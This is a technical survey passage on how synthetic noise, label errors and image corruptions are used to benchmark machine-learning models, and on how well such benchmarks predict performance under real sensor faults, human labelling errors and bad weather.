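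Unlike a recording, a simulation can also supply the true values. *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* (Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, 2015) added a switch that turns off the measurement noise, so an evaluator who runs that version can add noise to exact values and know the total. In the Beijing air-quality record, the original errors remain under any noise the evaluator adds. MuViS uses 500 ready-made runs of the simulated plant, so its inputs presumably contain the simulator's usual noise, and MuViS-C adds more.

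However, simulated data can be too regular. *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* warns that repeated runs are identical except for white Gaussian noise unless the user turns on random process disturbances. Without those disturbances, extra runs would add new noise but no new plant behaviour. On clean data, eight of the nine models in MuViS-C have errors between 0.051 and 0.055, while always predicting the mean gives about 0.067. This narrow range might mean that much of the remaining error is random noise in the target, which no model could predict.

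Bathelt and colleagues found that the simulator's original code drew measurement noise and process disturbances from one random sequence. Some numerical solvers call the code more often per time step than others, and each call used up random numbers for measurement noise. Changing the solver therefore changed the later disturbances, and with them the simulated temperature and pressure of the reactor. Bathelt and colleagues fixed this by giving noise and disturbances separate random states.

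A simulator can also produce conditions that are rare in practice. Ma and colleagues varied the share of unusual operating data in their simulated training sets from 0 to 10 per thousand. For a real industrial furnace, they had 2,175 samples in all and could not publish them because they might reveal sensitive information about the companies.

The largest difference between a real fault and one added to a finished file is feedback. Suppose a reactor's thermometer starts to read 3 degrees too high. The controller cools the reactor until the reading returns to its target, so the reading looks normal while the reactor is 3 degrees too cold and the cooling flow has changed. If an evaluator adds 3 degrees to the readings in a finished file, the reading is wrong and everything else stays the same, which is nearly the opposite pattern. Evaluators can't do better with a recording, because nobody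 knows how the plant would have reacted. With a simulator, they can put the fault between the sensor and the controller and run the plant again. MuViS-C corrupts finished files for all nine datasets, so even its results on Tennessee Eastman, a simulated plant, apply only to faults that the control system does not act on.

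## Noise added to labels and regression targets

The sensor benchmarks described so far corrupt a trained model's inputs and leave the target values clean. The same amount of noise can have quite different effects when it enters the targets or the training data instead. Errors in test targets can make a perfect model look mediocre, while errors in training inputs change the relationship the model learns. The damage from wrong training labels depends heavily on which examples receive them.

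### Noise on either side of a straight line

Suppose the true relationship is y = x, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. An evaluator adds noise e with mean 0 and variance 0.25, independent of x. A least-squares line fitted to plenty of data has the slope

slope = Cov(input, target) / Var(input)

If the noise goes into the target, the recorded target is x + e. The slope is Cov(x, x + e) / Var(x) = 1/1 = 1, so the model still finds the true line. Its measured score suffers, however, if the test targets are noisy too. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target, which here gives

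R² = 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8

No model given only x can exceed this ceiling, because x contains no information about e. The same line has an R² of 1 against clean targets.

If the noise goes into the training input instead, the recorded input is x + e and the target is still x. The slope becomes

Cov(x + e, x) / Var(x + e) = 1/1.25 = 0.8

The noise spreads the inputs out without moving the targets, so the fitted line is too flat. Statisticians call this attenuation or regression dilution, and more data does not correct it. Errors-in-variables methods can correct it if the size of the noise is known. Here, multiplying the slope by 1.25 restores the true value of 1.

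The flatter line still predicts better on noisy test inputs. A line with slope b has a mean squared error of (b − 1)² on clean inputs, which is smallest at b = 1, and (b − 1)² + 0.25b² on noisy ones, which is smallest at b = 0.8.

| | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean inputs (slope 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Trained on noisy inputs (slope 0.8) | 0.04 | 0.20 |

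The slope of 1 describes the underlying law, but 0.8 gives better predictions from the same noisy instrument. For test noise of variance v, the error is v with a slope of 1 and 0.04 + 0.64v with a slope of 0.8. These are equal at v = 1/9, so training on this noise reduces the error only if the test noise has a standard deviation above 1/3.

### Classical and Berkson error

Attenuation depends on how the error relates to the recorded value. In classical error, the instrument adds noise that is independent of the true value. In Berkson error, the true value varies around the recorded one, and this variation is independent of the recorded value. For example, an operator sets an oven to 180 degrees and writes down 180, but the actual temperature differs a little each time.

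Let w be the recorded setting and x = w + e the true temperature, with y = x as before. The slope is now Cov(w, w + e) / Var(w) = 1, so the noise does not attenuate it, although predictions are still off by e. Curved relationships shift somewhat. If y = x², the average y at setting w is w² + 0.25 instead of w².

An evaluator who adds independent noise to a column of published readings always creates classical error relative to them. This poorly imitates the Berkson error in data whose inputs are settings, or regional averages assigned to individuals, because it flattens slopes that Berkson error would leave unchanged. To imitate Berkson error, the evaluator would have to keep the recorded inputs w fixed and generate new targets from w + e, which requires a known formula or a simulator.

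### Three kinds of wrong label

For a classifier with K classes, the target is a label, and noise replaces one class with another. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) distinguishes three noise models.

| Noise model | Chance that true class i becomes label j |
|---|---|
| Uniform (symmetric) | ε/(K − 1) for every wrong class |
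| Class-dependent | a fixed Tᵢⱼ, higher for classes that look alike |
| Instance-dependent | varies with the individual example as well |

Uniform flips resemble zero-mean noise in a regression target. The true class remains the most common label for any kind of image as long as 1 − ε is greater than ε/(K − 1), which for ten classes holds for ε below 90%. If each class flips to only one other class, the limit is 50%. Instance-dependent noise has no such safe rate. If annotators always mislabel the same tenth of the images, the overall error rate is only 10%, but the classifier will learn those mistakes more firmly as it trains on more data.

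Uniform flips also do harm in practice, because a large network can memorize individual wrong labels. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes the usual way to keep comparisons fair, which is to train every method on the same fixed file of noisy labels for each dataset, noise type, noise rate and seed.

Wrong test labels limit the score a model can reach, as noisy regression targets do. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped uniformly among the other K − 1 classes, a classifier with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε/(K − 1). For ten classes and ε = 40%, a perfect classifier scores 60%, and a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 5.6, which preserves the ranking. Instance-dependent test errors can reverse a ranking, since a model that shares the annotators' mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them. Both label benchmarks below avoid the problem by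 testing against the original labels.

### CILN: corrupted inputs that lead to wrong labels

Islam and colleagues built CILN (Corruption-Induced Label Noise) to create instance-dependent label errors with a known cause. They corrupt an example at severity 1, 3 or 5 and give it to a pool of trained classifiers, called voters. They average the voters' probabilities to get a soft label. For training methods that need a single label, they pick one voter at random and use its prediction. In one example, lowering the contrast of a dog photograph hides the fur and snout until "cat" becomes a plausible answer.

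| Dataset | Voters | Settings | Examples per setting | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 4 | 45 | 22,500 | 8.3–75.0% |
| MNIST (digits) | 4 | 30 | 27,000 | 5.9–71.5% |
| Adult (census records) | 5 | 15 | 13,566 | 14.7–26.3% |

The image corruptions come from CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C. For the census records, Islam and colleagues deleted values, added Gaussian noise or multiplied numbers by 10 to 1,000, as a mix-up of units might. They left out seven of the 37 candidate MNIST settings because those caused almost no label errors, so the suite favours corruptions that cause more of them.

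One check that CILN's label errors depend on the example is the mean squared distance between each example's label probabilities and the average for its class. This distance is zero for class-dependent noise and positive in every CILN setting. A positive value was almost inevitable, however, because classifiers give different probabilities for different images. A comparison with PL-IDN, an existing benchmark in which deliberately imperfect classifiers label clean photographs, is more informative. With 19.4% wrong labels, the distance is 0.121 for PL-IDN and 0.127 for CILN's moderate snow setting.

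The two benchmarks therefore make it possible to vary the source of the wrong labels while keeping their rate about the same. Islam and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 photographs with the wrong labels from each source, then measured accuracy on clean test data. Besides standard training, they tried two methods designed for noisy labels. Co-Teaching trains two networks, and each selects low-loss examples (those whose labels it already predicts well) for the other to learn from. DivideMix uses the loss to separate examples whose labels are probably correct from suspect ones, then treats the suspect examples as unlabelled.

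| Source of wrong labels | Rate | Standard training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| CILN, mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| CILN, moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| CILN, severe contrast loss | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
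| CILN, moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

When up to about 20% of labels are wrong, the source of the errors hardly matters. Near 50%, whether Co-Teaching is worth using depends on the source. Co-Teaching beats standard training by 2.5 points on PL-IDN but trails it by about 16 points on the two CILN settings.

Islam and colleagues trace the failure to what they call attractor classes. Gaussian noise makes many photographs look like frogs to the voters, so the share of "frog" labels rises by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images labelled "frog" show one. In PL-IDN's high-noise set, the share of "truck" labels rises most, by 8 percentage points. When so many wrong labels are the same, a network learns them quickly and their loss is low, so Co-Teaching keeps them and may discard correct labels.

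They also suggest that wrong labels are easy to learn because the labels fit the corrupted image. This can't be the main reason under Gaussian noise, because Co-Teaching scored 44.9% when it trained on clean photographs, which didn't show the noise, and 44.7% when it trained on the noisy ones. The concentration of errors in a few classes is a better explanation. Pre-existing ambiguity doesn't explain the gap either, because Co-Teaching still trailed standard training by 10 to 12 points in these two settings after Islam and colleagues had removed every image that any voter misclassified before corruption.

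DivideMix was about 15 points worse than standard training even with 11% wrong labels from PL-IDN. This suggests that its settings did not suit the experiment, which makes its results harder to interpret. All the training results come from CIFAR-10 with three seeds. Islam and colleagues also note that another pool of voters might produce different attractor classes.

### Errors made by people

CILN's labels come from classifiers, so its labelling errors may not resemble those of human annotators. Islam and colleagues compared the labels with CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical label distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With about 48% of labels wrong, the distance was 0.49 for CILN's contrast loss and 0.74 for PL-IDN. But people labelled the undamaged photographs and were mostly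 right, so the distance rises steadily with the noise rate. The comparison does not measure how people would label a badly corrupted photograph.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected training labels that contain human errors. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several sets of labels. Labels from a single worker are wrong for about 18% of images, and majority-vote labels are wrong for 9%. The "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, is wrong for 40%.

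Human annotators make the same mistake on the same image more often than they would if their errors were independent. All three workers gave the same label to 60.27% of images and the correct label to 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for about 240 images. Independent uniform errors at the same rates would produce about three such images. Confusion between similar classes, such as trucks and cars, explains part of this. To test whether errors also depend on the individual image, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar-looking images and compared the pattern of errors across groups. The pattern varied far more than it would if the noise depended only on class (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

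They then generated synthetic labels with the same class-to-class error rates as the human ones and trained the same methods on both. The table shows accuracy on clean test data for the "worst" set. The synthetic column is calculated from the gaps they report.

| Method | Human errors | Synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Forward T (corrects for class-dependent flips) | 79.8% | 86.9% |
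| Peer Loss (a noise-tolerant loss function) | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Co-teaching+ (a variant of Co-Teaching) | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 92.9% |

On the synthetic labels, three of the four special methods appear to give no benefit, and Co-teaching+ is slightly worse than standard training. On human errors, Co-teaching+ is 5.6 points better than standard training. The more realistic noise makes the special methods look more useful in this comparison, whereas CILN's high-noise settings make Co-Teaching look harmful. Neither result supports a general rule that realistic noise makes these methods perform better or worse.

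The gap between human and synthetic errors varies by method and dataset. A method called ELR did 1.6 points better on the human labels than on the synthetic ones, and on CIFAR-100 no gap exceeded 1.4 points in either direction.

More recent studies find that some conclusions carry over well from uniform label flips to human errors. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, studied methods that train on only the most informative part of a dataset. With 10% uniform flips, training on the quarter of CIFAR-10 ranked highest by a common error-based score gave 27.5% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter, because mislabelled images have large errors. The score also failed in a preregistered test on CIFAR-10N, whose labels contain human errors. *LARP* (2025), on filtering data before training, and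 *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), on signs of memorization, also report similar behaviour under both kinds of noise.

These three studies rely on the fact that networks tend to learn wrong labels less easily than correct ones. Rankings of training methods depend on finer details of the noise and seem to hold less reliably when the noise changes. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports that several methods with strong results on synthetic flips did worse on Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with real annotation errors, though the photographs differ as well as the noise. Some researchers now report results for all the main types of label noise side by side. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), for example, tests uniform, class-dependent, instance-dependent and human errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

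### Target noise in symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, instead of fitting the constants of a formula chosen in advance. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues introduced its standard benchmark, SRBench, in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021). It includes 130 problems with known answers, most of them from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The noise goes into the targets, and *ParFam* (2023) gives the rule:

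yᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ² · mean of y²)

The noise level σ is 0, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. At the highest level, the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the target's root-mean-square value.

SRBench counts a problem as solved if the formula's R² on test data is above 0.999, and *MorphingNet* (2026) specifies that R² is computed against noise-free targets. This is necessary because at σ = 0.1, the noise variance is at least 1% of the target's variance. Against noisy targets, even the true formula could not score above 1/1.01, or about 0.990, so every method would have a success rate of zero.

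Scoring against clean targets reveals the differences between methods. MRGP, an older method, solves 83% of the problems at σ = 0.01 and 3% at σ = 0.1. *MorphingNet* reports that the strongest methods still solve 66% to 70% at σ = 0.1, and that its own method solves 96% to 97% at the three lower levels. The strongest methods probably fail because the noise leads the search to a wrong formula, not because the data contain too little information. With 10,000 training rows, fitting five constants in the correct formula would lower R² by only about 5 × 0.01/10,000 = 0.000005 for a target with mean zero.

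Success rates also depend on how strictly a paper applies the threshold. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025) describes its method, Brush, as robust to noise because it solves 84.1% of problems without noise and 83.6% at the highest noise level. The 83.6% rate is based on R² to only three significant figures. For R² to four significant figures, the paper reports only that the rate stays above 50% at every noise level.

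In *Call for Action*, Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) present the current edition of SRBench. They call it SRBench 2.0, although the project's website uses that number for the 2021 version. The new edition tests 25 methods on 24 datasets, with 30 fixed seeds for each. Five datasets come from known equations with 1% to 20% noise, and several others are historical measurements, such as Hubble's data on the distances and speeds of galaxies.

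This edition scores formulas against held-out data that contain the noise, so the ceiling applies. Imai Aldeia and colleagues point out that the accepted equations do not always reach an R² of 1, and that a more complex formula with a higher R² has often just fitted the noise. For Hubble's data, the formula closest to the accepted law has an R² of 0.86. Small test sets also make the scores harder to interpret. Hubble's has only eight of the 32 data points, and the main plots show each method's best result from 30 runs, which may be a lucky one. The authors therefore plot accuracy against formula length and mark where the accepted equation lies.

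*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt et al., 2026) avoids the ceiling by comparing formulas instead of predictions. It adds noise only to the training data, and a method succeeds if its formula equals the true one, apart from a constant offset or factor. This catches errors that R² can miss. For large x and slightly noisy data, for instance, x² and x² + log x fit about equally well, but only one of them is the true formula. However, because the score allows for offsets and factors, it can't detect two common sensor faults. If the instrument that recorded the targets always read 3 units or 10% too high, a method that reproduced the error exactly would still count as having found the true formula.

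## Tests of synthetic corruptions against real conditions

A few research groups have compared how models perform under synthetic corruptions and under bad real-world conditions, mostly on roads. Model rankings on the two tests often roughly agree. It is harder to show that the corruptions themselves explain this agreement, because models that do well on clean data tend to do well on both tests.

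### Three levels of proxy validity

Synthetic corruptions can predict real results at three levels:

- Same absolute error: a model that mislabels 12% of images in synthetic fog also mislabels about 12% in real fog.
- Same ranking: the model that does best in synthetic fog also does best in real fog.
- Same way of failing: a model that misses pedestrians in synthetic fog also misses them in real fog, instead of reporting pedestrians who aren't there.

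An operator who has to guarantee an error limit needs the synthetic test to give the same absolute error as real conditions. Someone choosing between models needs only the same ranking, which *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats as the minimum for a synthetic benchmark. An engineer designing alarms and backups needs the test to show how the model fails in real conditions. Matching error rates don't guarantee this, because different mistakes can add up to the same rate.

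*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that detect road debris in drone photographs, and the synthetic and real results agreed only on how the models ranked. The real set had 76 photographs, and the synthetic set had 200 images in which an image generator had added debris to real scenes. The F1 score penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

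| Model | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False alarms per image, real | False alarms per image, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

The order is the same on both sets, but every score is lower on the synthetic one. Rex-Omni misses just over 3 of about 5.5 pieces of debris per image on both sets, but on synthetic images it also raises three false alarms for every miss. A developer who saw only the synthetic results would therefore focus on reducing false alarms, although misses are the more common error on real photographs.

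Even the agreement in ranking is partly uncertain. When Zhi and colleagues resampled the images, only Gemini's lead over each of the other three was clear on both sets. In a second test, with different detectors and different generated images, the detector that did best on real photographs came last on the synthetic ones. But the four detectors were within 2.2 points of one another on the real photographs, and Zhi and colleagues did not compute confidence intervals for this test.

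### Cityscapes and real bad weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in ordinary weather. For the synthetic test, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 to the 500 Cityscapes validation images. For the real test, they used ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

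The score was mean intersection over union, an average over classes. Each class's value is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct map assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The study lists 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor for Cityscapes.

The table gives the correlation r between the models' synthetic and real scores. The last column converts r into the chance that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both tests. For normally distributed scores, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, and guessing would give 50%.

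| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, so researchers don't need to collect real images of bad conditions. They add that individual corruptions are not universally reliable. The average helps separate strong models from weak ones, but it would put about one pair in four in the wrong order. It would misorder more pairs among models with similar scores, and those are the models a buyer is most likely to be choosing between.

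The results for single conditions are less certain because there are only 26 models. The 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related. Six, for example, are different sizes of one design.

A corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it predicts. Frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Brightness correlated only weakly with performance at night, but it lightens images instead of darkening them, so this result doesn't show how well a serious simulation of night would predict performance. The suite doesn't include a rain corruption.

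The study also used only one severity. *CNS-Bench* (2025) varied the strength of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption over seven levels and found that the ranking of classifiers can change with the level. Agnihotri and colleagues say that testing other severities would be a useful extension.

ACDC covers weather and lighting conditions, none of which isolates electronic sensor noise. Night photographs usually have more of this noise, but they also have headlights, glare and deep shadow. The synthetic average includes three noise corruptions that have no matching real condition, so the correlation of 0.759 is not evidence about them. The comparisons with measured camera noise are more relevant for sensor noise.

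### Clean accuracy as a common cause

Suppose some models are simply better at segmentation than others. They will score higher on Cityscapes, on corrupted Cityscapes and on ACDC, and the last two scores will correlate even if the corruptions have nothing in common with real weather. Partial correlation measures what is left after removing the effect of the clean score:

r(S, R | C) = [r(S, R) − r(S, C)·r(R, C)] / √[(1 − r(S, C)²)(1 − r(R, C)²)]

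Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores on synthetic corruptions with raw scores under real conditions without controlling for scores on clean data, so their result fits either of two cases. If clean scores had a correlation of 0.87 with both sets of scores, controlling for them would shrink a raw correlation of 0.759 to 0.01. If both correlations with clean scores were 0.7, it would shrink to 0.53.

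These models could plausibly have this problem. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study from the same group at the University of Mannheim, found that segmentation models with higher scores on clean images generally also scored higher under their worst corruption. DeepLabV3, an older design, was an exception, doing poorly under corruption despite reasonable clean scores.

Someone who just wants the best model for snowy roads may not care why it is the best. But accuracy on clean test images might predict which model that is as well as accuracy on a corrupted benchmark does, so the corrupted benchmark is worth running only if it predicts better.

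### Effective robustness

In 2020, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* proposed a way to separate robustness from clean accuracy. In its example, model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

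Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on the shifted set with the accuracy that one would expect from its clean accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β is a trend fitted to 78 models trained without any special robustness method. To fit it, the researchers converted each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)) and drew a straight line through the results. If the line predicted shifted accuracies of 70% for A and 82% for B, A's effective robustness would be +5 points and B's would be −6.

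A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both test sets. The same paper therefore defines relative robustness, the change in a given model's accuracy on the shifted test set when the method is applied. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

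The paper used this measure to check whether corruption benchmarks predict performance on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to imitate the original ImageNet test set. For the ordinary models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. For the other models, which had special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

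ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so it tests general robustness and provides little evidence about how models handle fog or noise. Results were better on some other shifts. A network trained with the image distortions of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

Windmann and colleagues describe a version of this measure for sensor faults. It is how far a forecaster's average error under faults falls below the level predicted from its error on clean data. They note that the result depends on the reference models and does not identify which fault hurts a model most. A trend fitted to the seven forecasters in SensorFault-Bench would also be very uncertain.

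The same method would settle much of the doubt about the ACDC result. It involves fitting two trends against clean scores, one for corrupted Cityscapes and one for ACDC, and then correlating the models' deviations from the two trends. This needs only three scores per model and no new photographs.

### Ranking reversals in driving videos

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on multiple-choice questions about videos. The synthetic set includes driving videos with artificial rain, snow, darkness and fog, and the real set has 572 driving videos recorded in such conditions. Some pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the two sets. The table shows the accuracy of two models of the same size.

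| Condition | MiniCPM-V 4.5, synthetic | Cosmos-Reason2, synthetic | MiniCPM-V 4.5, real | Cosmos-Reason2, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 64.3% | 60.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Snow | 62.5% | 58.8% | 67.6% | 71.9% |
| Night | 65.3% | 63.1% | 69.3% | 74.3% |
| Fog | 63.3% | 62.7% | 74.3% | 86.3% |

MiniCPM-V leads in all four synthetic conditions but trails in all four real ones. He et al. found the same reversal between larger models. They note that the two sets also differ in their scenes and questions, so the artificial weather may not be the cause of the reversal.

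Across all 23 models, the rankings agree much better than these pairs suggest. The rank correlation between accuracy on the synthetic driving videos and accuracy on the real ones, calculated from the published tables, is 0.87. But the correlation is also 0.87 when the synthetic set's videos are tested before corruption, so adding artificial weather made the test harder without making it better at predicting the real ranking.

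The comparison is inexact because the clean figure also includes videos of daily life. When the corrupted figure includes them too, its correlation with real accuracy is 0.85. MiniCPM-V also led Cosmos-Reason2 on the clean videos, by 79.1% to 76.9%, which suggests the reversal comes from the scenes and questions.

Training on the corruptions can further weaken the link between synthetic and real scores. He and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the synthetic set, which raised its real accuracy from 76.7% to 81.1%. When they varied the training settings, two versions trained for equally long at different learning rates scored 87.4% and 87.3% on synthetic validation data, but 75.0% and 81.8% on real videos. The synthetic scores therefore could not be used to pick the better version.

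### Camera tracking: lost or drifting

Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) software works out a camera's path while building a map of its surroundings. With a single camera, the task is called monocular SLAM. An error in one frame can affect all later positions, so a corruption can do more lasting harm than in a task that treats each image separately. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, tested three systems:

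- ORB-SLAM2 tracks distinctive points that a hand-designed algorithm finds in each image.
- DPVO tracks small image patches with a neural network and refines only the recent part of the path.
- DROID-SLAM uses a neural network to match whole images and refines the entire path.

The study used 115 synthetically corrupted versions of one drive from KITTI, a driving dataset. Of these, 65 had image-level corruptions such as noise, blur and brightness changes, and 35 had effects that take the scene's depth into account, such as fog that thickens with distance. The other 15 combined a contrast change with rain, fog or a brightness change. For real conditions, the study used four drives from another dataset, 4Seasons: a cloudy afternoon for reference, a rainy afternoon, a winter morning and an evening.

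Thomas and colleagues recorded whether a run produced a usable path before measuring its error, which is the root-mean-square distance between the estimated and true positions after alignment. If they had averaged the error alone, a system that produced no usable path on any difficult drive could have looked accurate. Some runs were missing, so the totals in the table vary.

| Corruptions | ORB-SLAM2 runs with a usable path | Cases where DPVO had a lower error than DROID-SLAM |
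|---|---|---|
| Image-level | 37 of 63 | 30 of 43 |
| Depth-aware | 15 of 23 | 0 of 33 |
| Combined | 10 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

ORB-SLAM2 often lost tracking, and under Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow it produced no usable path at any recorded severity. The two neural systems always returned a path, but under depth-aware and combined corruptions it was often more than 100 metres off. An operator can switch to another sensor when tracking is lost, but a smooth, wrong path may go unnoticed.

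Which neural system did better also depended on the type of corruption. DPVO usually beat DROID-SLAM under image-level corruptions but always lost to it under depth-aware ones.

Thomas and colleagues averaged the results for each combined corruption over its five severities to compare them with real drives. A positive number means DROID-SLAM's error was lower than DPVO's by that many metres.

| Synthetic corruption | Real drive | Lead, synthetic | Lead, real |
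|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | Rainy afternoon | 17.96 | 16.40 |
| Fog and contrast | Winter morning | 2.27 | 5.15 |
| Brightness and contrast | Evening | 5.51 | −10.85 |

The synthetic ranking matched the real one in two of three conditions, which is weak evidence that such rankings transfer. DROID-SLAM led in all three synthetic averages, so always choosing DROID-SLAM would have been right just as often. Coin tosses would match at least two of the three results half the time. The real drives also followed different routes, and the ranking of DPVO and DROID-SLAM varied by route even on clean KITTI data. Each result comes from a single run.

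Thomas and colleagues recommend starting with simple image-level corruptions, then using more physical ones, and finally checking against real recordings. Their evening result shows why the last step is necessary. DPVO did better than DROID-SLAM in the real evening recordings and at every tested severity when only brightness or only contrast was changed, but DROID-SLAM did better in the more elaborate low-light simulation. The simpler corruptions may have matched the real result by chance, but greater physical detail did not guarantee a better prediction.

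Higher severity did not always make the test harder. As depth-aware rain increased from severity 1 to 5, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres. The published comparison with real weather covers only how the two neural systems rank, so it is unclear whether ORB-SLAM2 loses track as often in real rain and snow as in the simulations.

### Synthetic weather that matches real images

One way to make a corruption more realistic is to adjust it until its images resemble real ones. *CrowdCC* does this for two of its 23 corruptions, rain and snow, using photographs that the crowd dataset JHU-Crowd++ labels as showing real weather. It uses simple image statistics chosen to distinguish those photographs from clear-weather ones, namely contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. At each severity, the synthetic images had to fall between the 10th and 90th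 percentiles of the real ones on these statistics.

This check rules out rain that is far too strong or has the wrong tint. It can't establish that models will rank the same way in real rain, because very different images can share the same statistics. For example, shuffling a photograph's pixels doesn't change its average brightness, overall contrast or average saturation, but no model could then count the people in it. A crowd counter depends on small, head-sized shapes, and these statistics don't measure whether a rain streak hides a head or looks like one.

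The permitted range is also wide. It covers four fifths of the real photographs, and the light, moderate and high settings all have to fit inside it. Different models could score best on two rain simulations that both pass.

Close resemblance isn't necessary for a good prediction either. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their synthetic snow looks different from real snow to people, yet it had the highest correlation of the conditions they compared. A good prediction depends on whether the simulated and real conditions remove the information that the models use, which is hard to judge by eye.

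*CrowdCC* acknowledges that its model rankings may not hold in real weather. JHU-Crowd++ might allow a direct test if enough of its test photographs show real rain or snow. Researchers could rank the 26 models on those photographs and compare the result with the rankings under synthetic weather and on clear photographs.

### Recorded faults in industrial sensors

It is still unknown whether models for industrial sensors would rank the same way under recorded faults as under synthetic ones. SensorFault-Bench and MuViS-C inject all their faults by formula, so their published scores don't show this. The road studies don't show it either, because fog and darkness have little in common with a drifting pressure gauge.

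A comparison of synthetic corruptions with real faults would start with recorded faults whose start, end and type can be confirmed from a maintenance log. Evaluators also have to know the correct output during the fault. This is easiest for a virtual sensor, because a separate instrument measures the target. In forecasting, a fault in the target channel would corrupt the values used for scoring, so the test would need a second sensor measuring the same quantity.

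The researchers would then inject faults into fault-free recordings from the same plant. Sensors may fail more often during start-up, in heat or under heavy load, so the fault-free periods should match the fault episodes in operating conditions. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the fault with the effect of those conditions. The researchers should also set the size and duration of the injected faults from one group of real fault episodes and test on another, so that they don't tune the simulation to the episodes used to test it.

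When a second, working sensor recorded the same quantity, subtracting its readings from the faulty ones gives the actual error over time, apart from the second sensor's own small error. The researchers could add this recorded error to data from other, fault-free periods and then compare four versions of each fault: Gaussian noise of equal size, a fitted formula, the replayed error and the original episode. If the fitted formula and the replayed error produced different model rankings, the cause would be the formula. If those two rankings matched but differed from the ranking on the original episode, the cause would more likely be the operating conditions or how the control system reacted to the fault.

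All models should stay frozen, with their settings chosen on clean data. The test needs many more models than the seven in SensorFault-Bench, because with seven, an observed correlation of 0.76 would have a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.96. Including several models with similar clean errors would also help, because clean error cannot explain differences between them.

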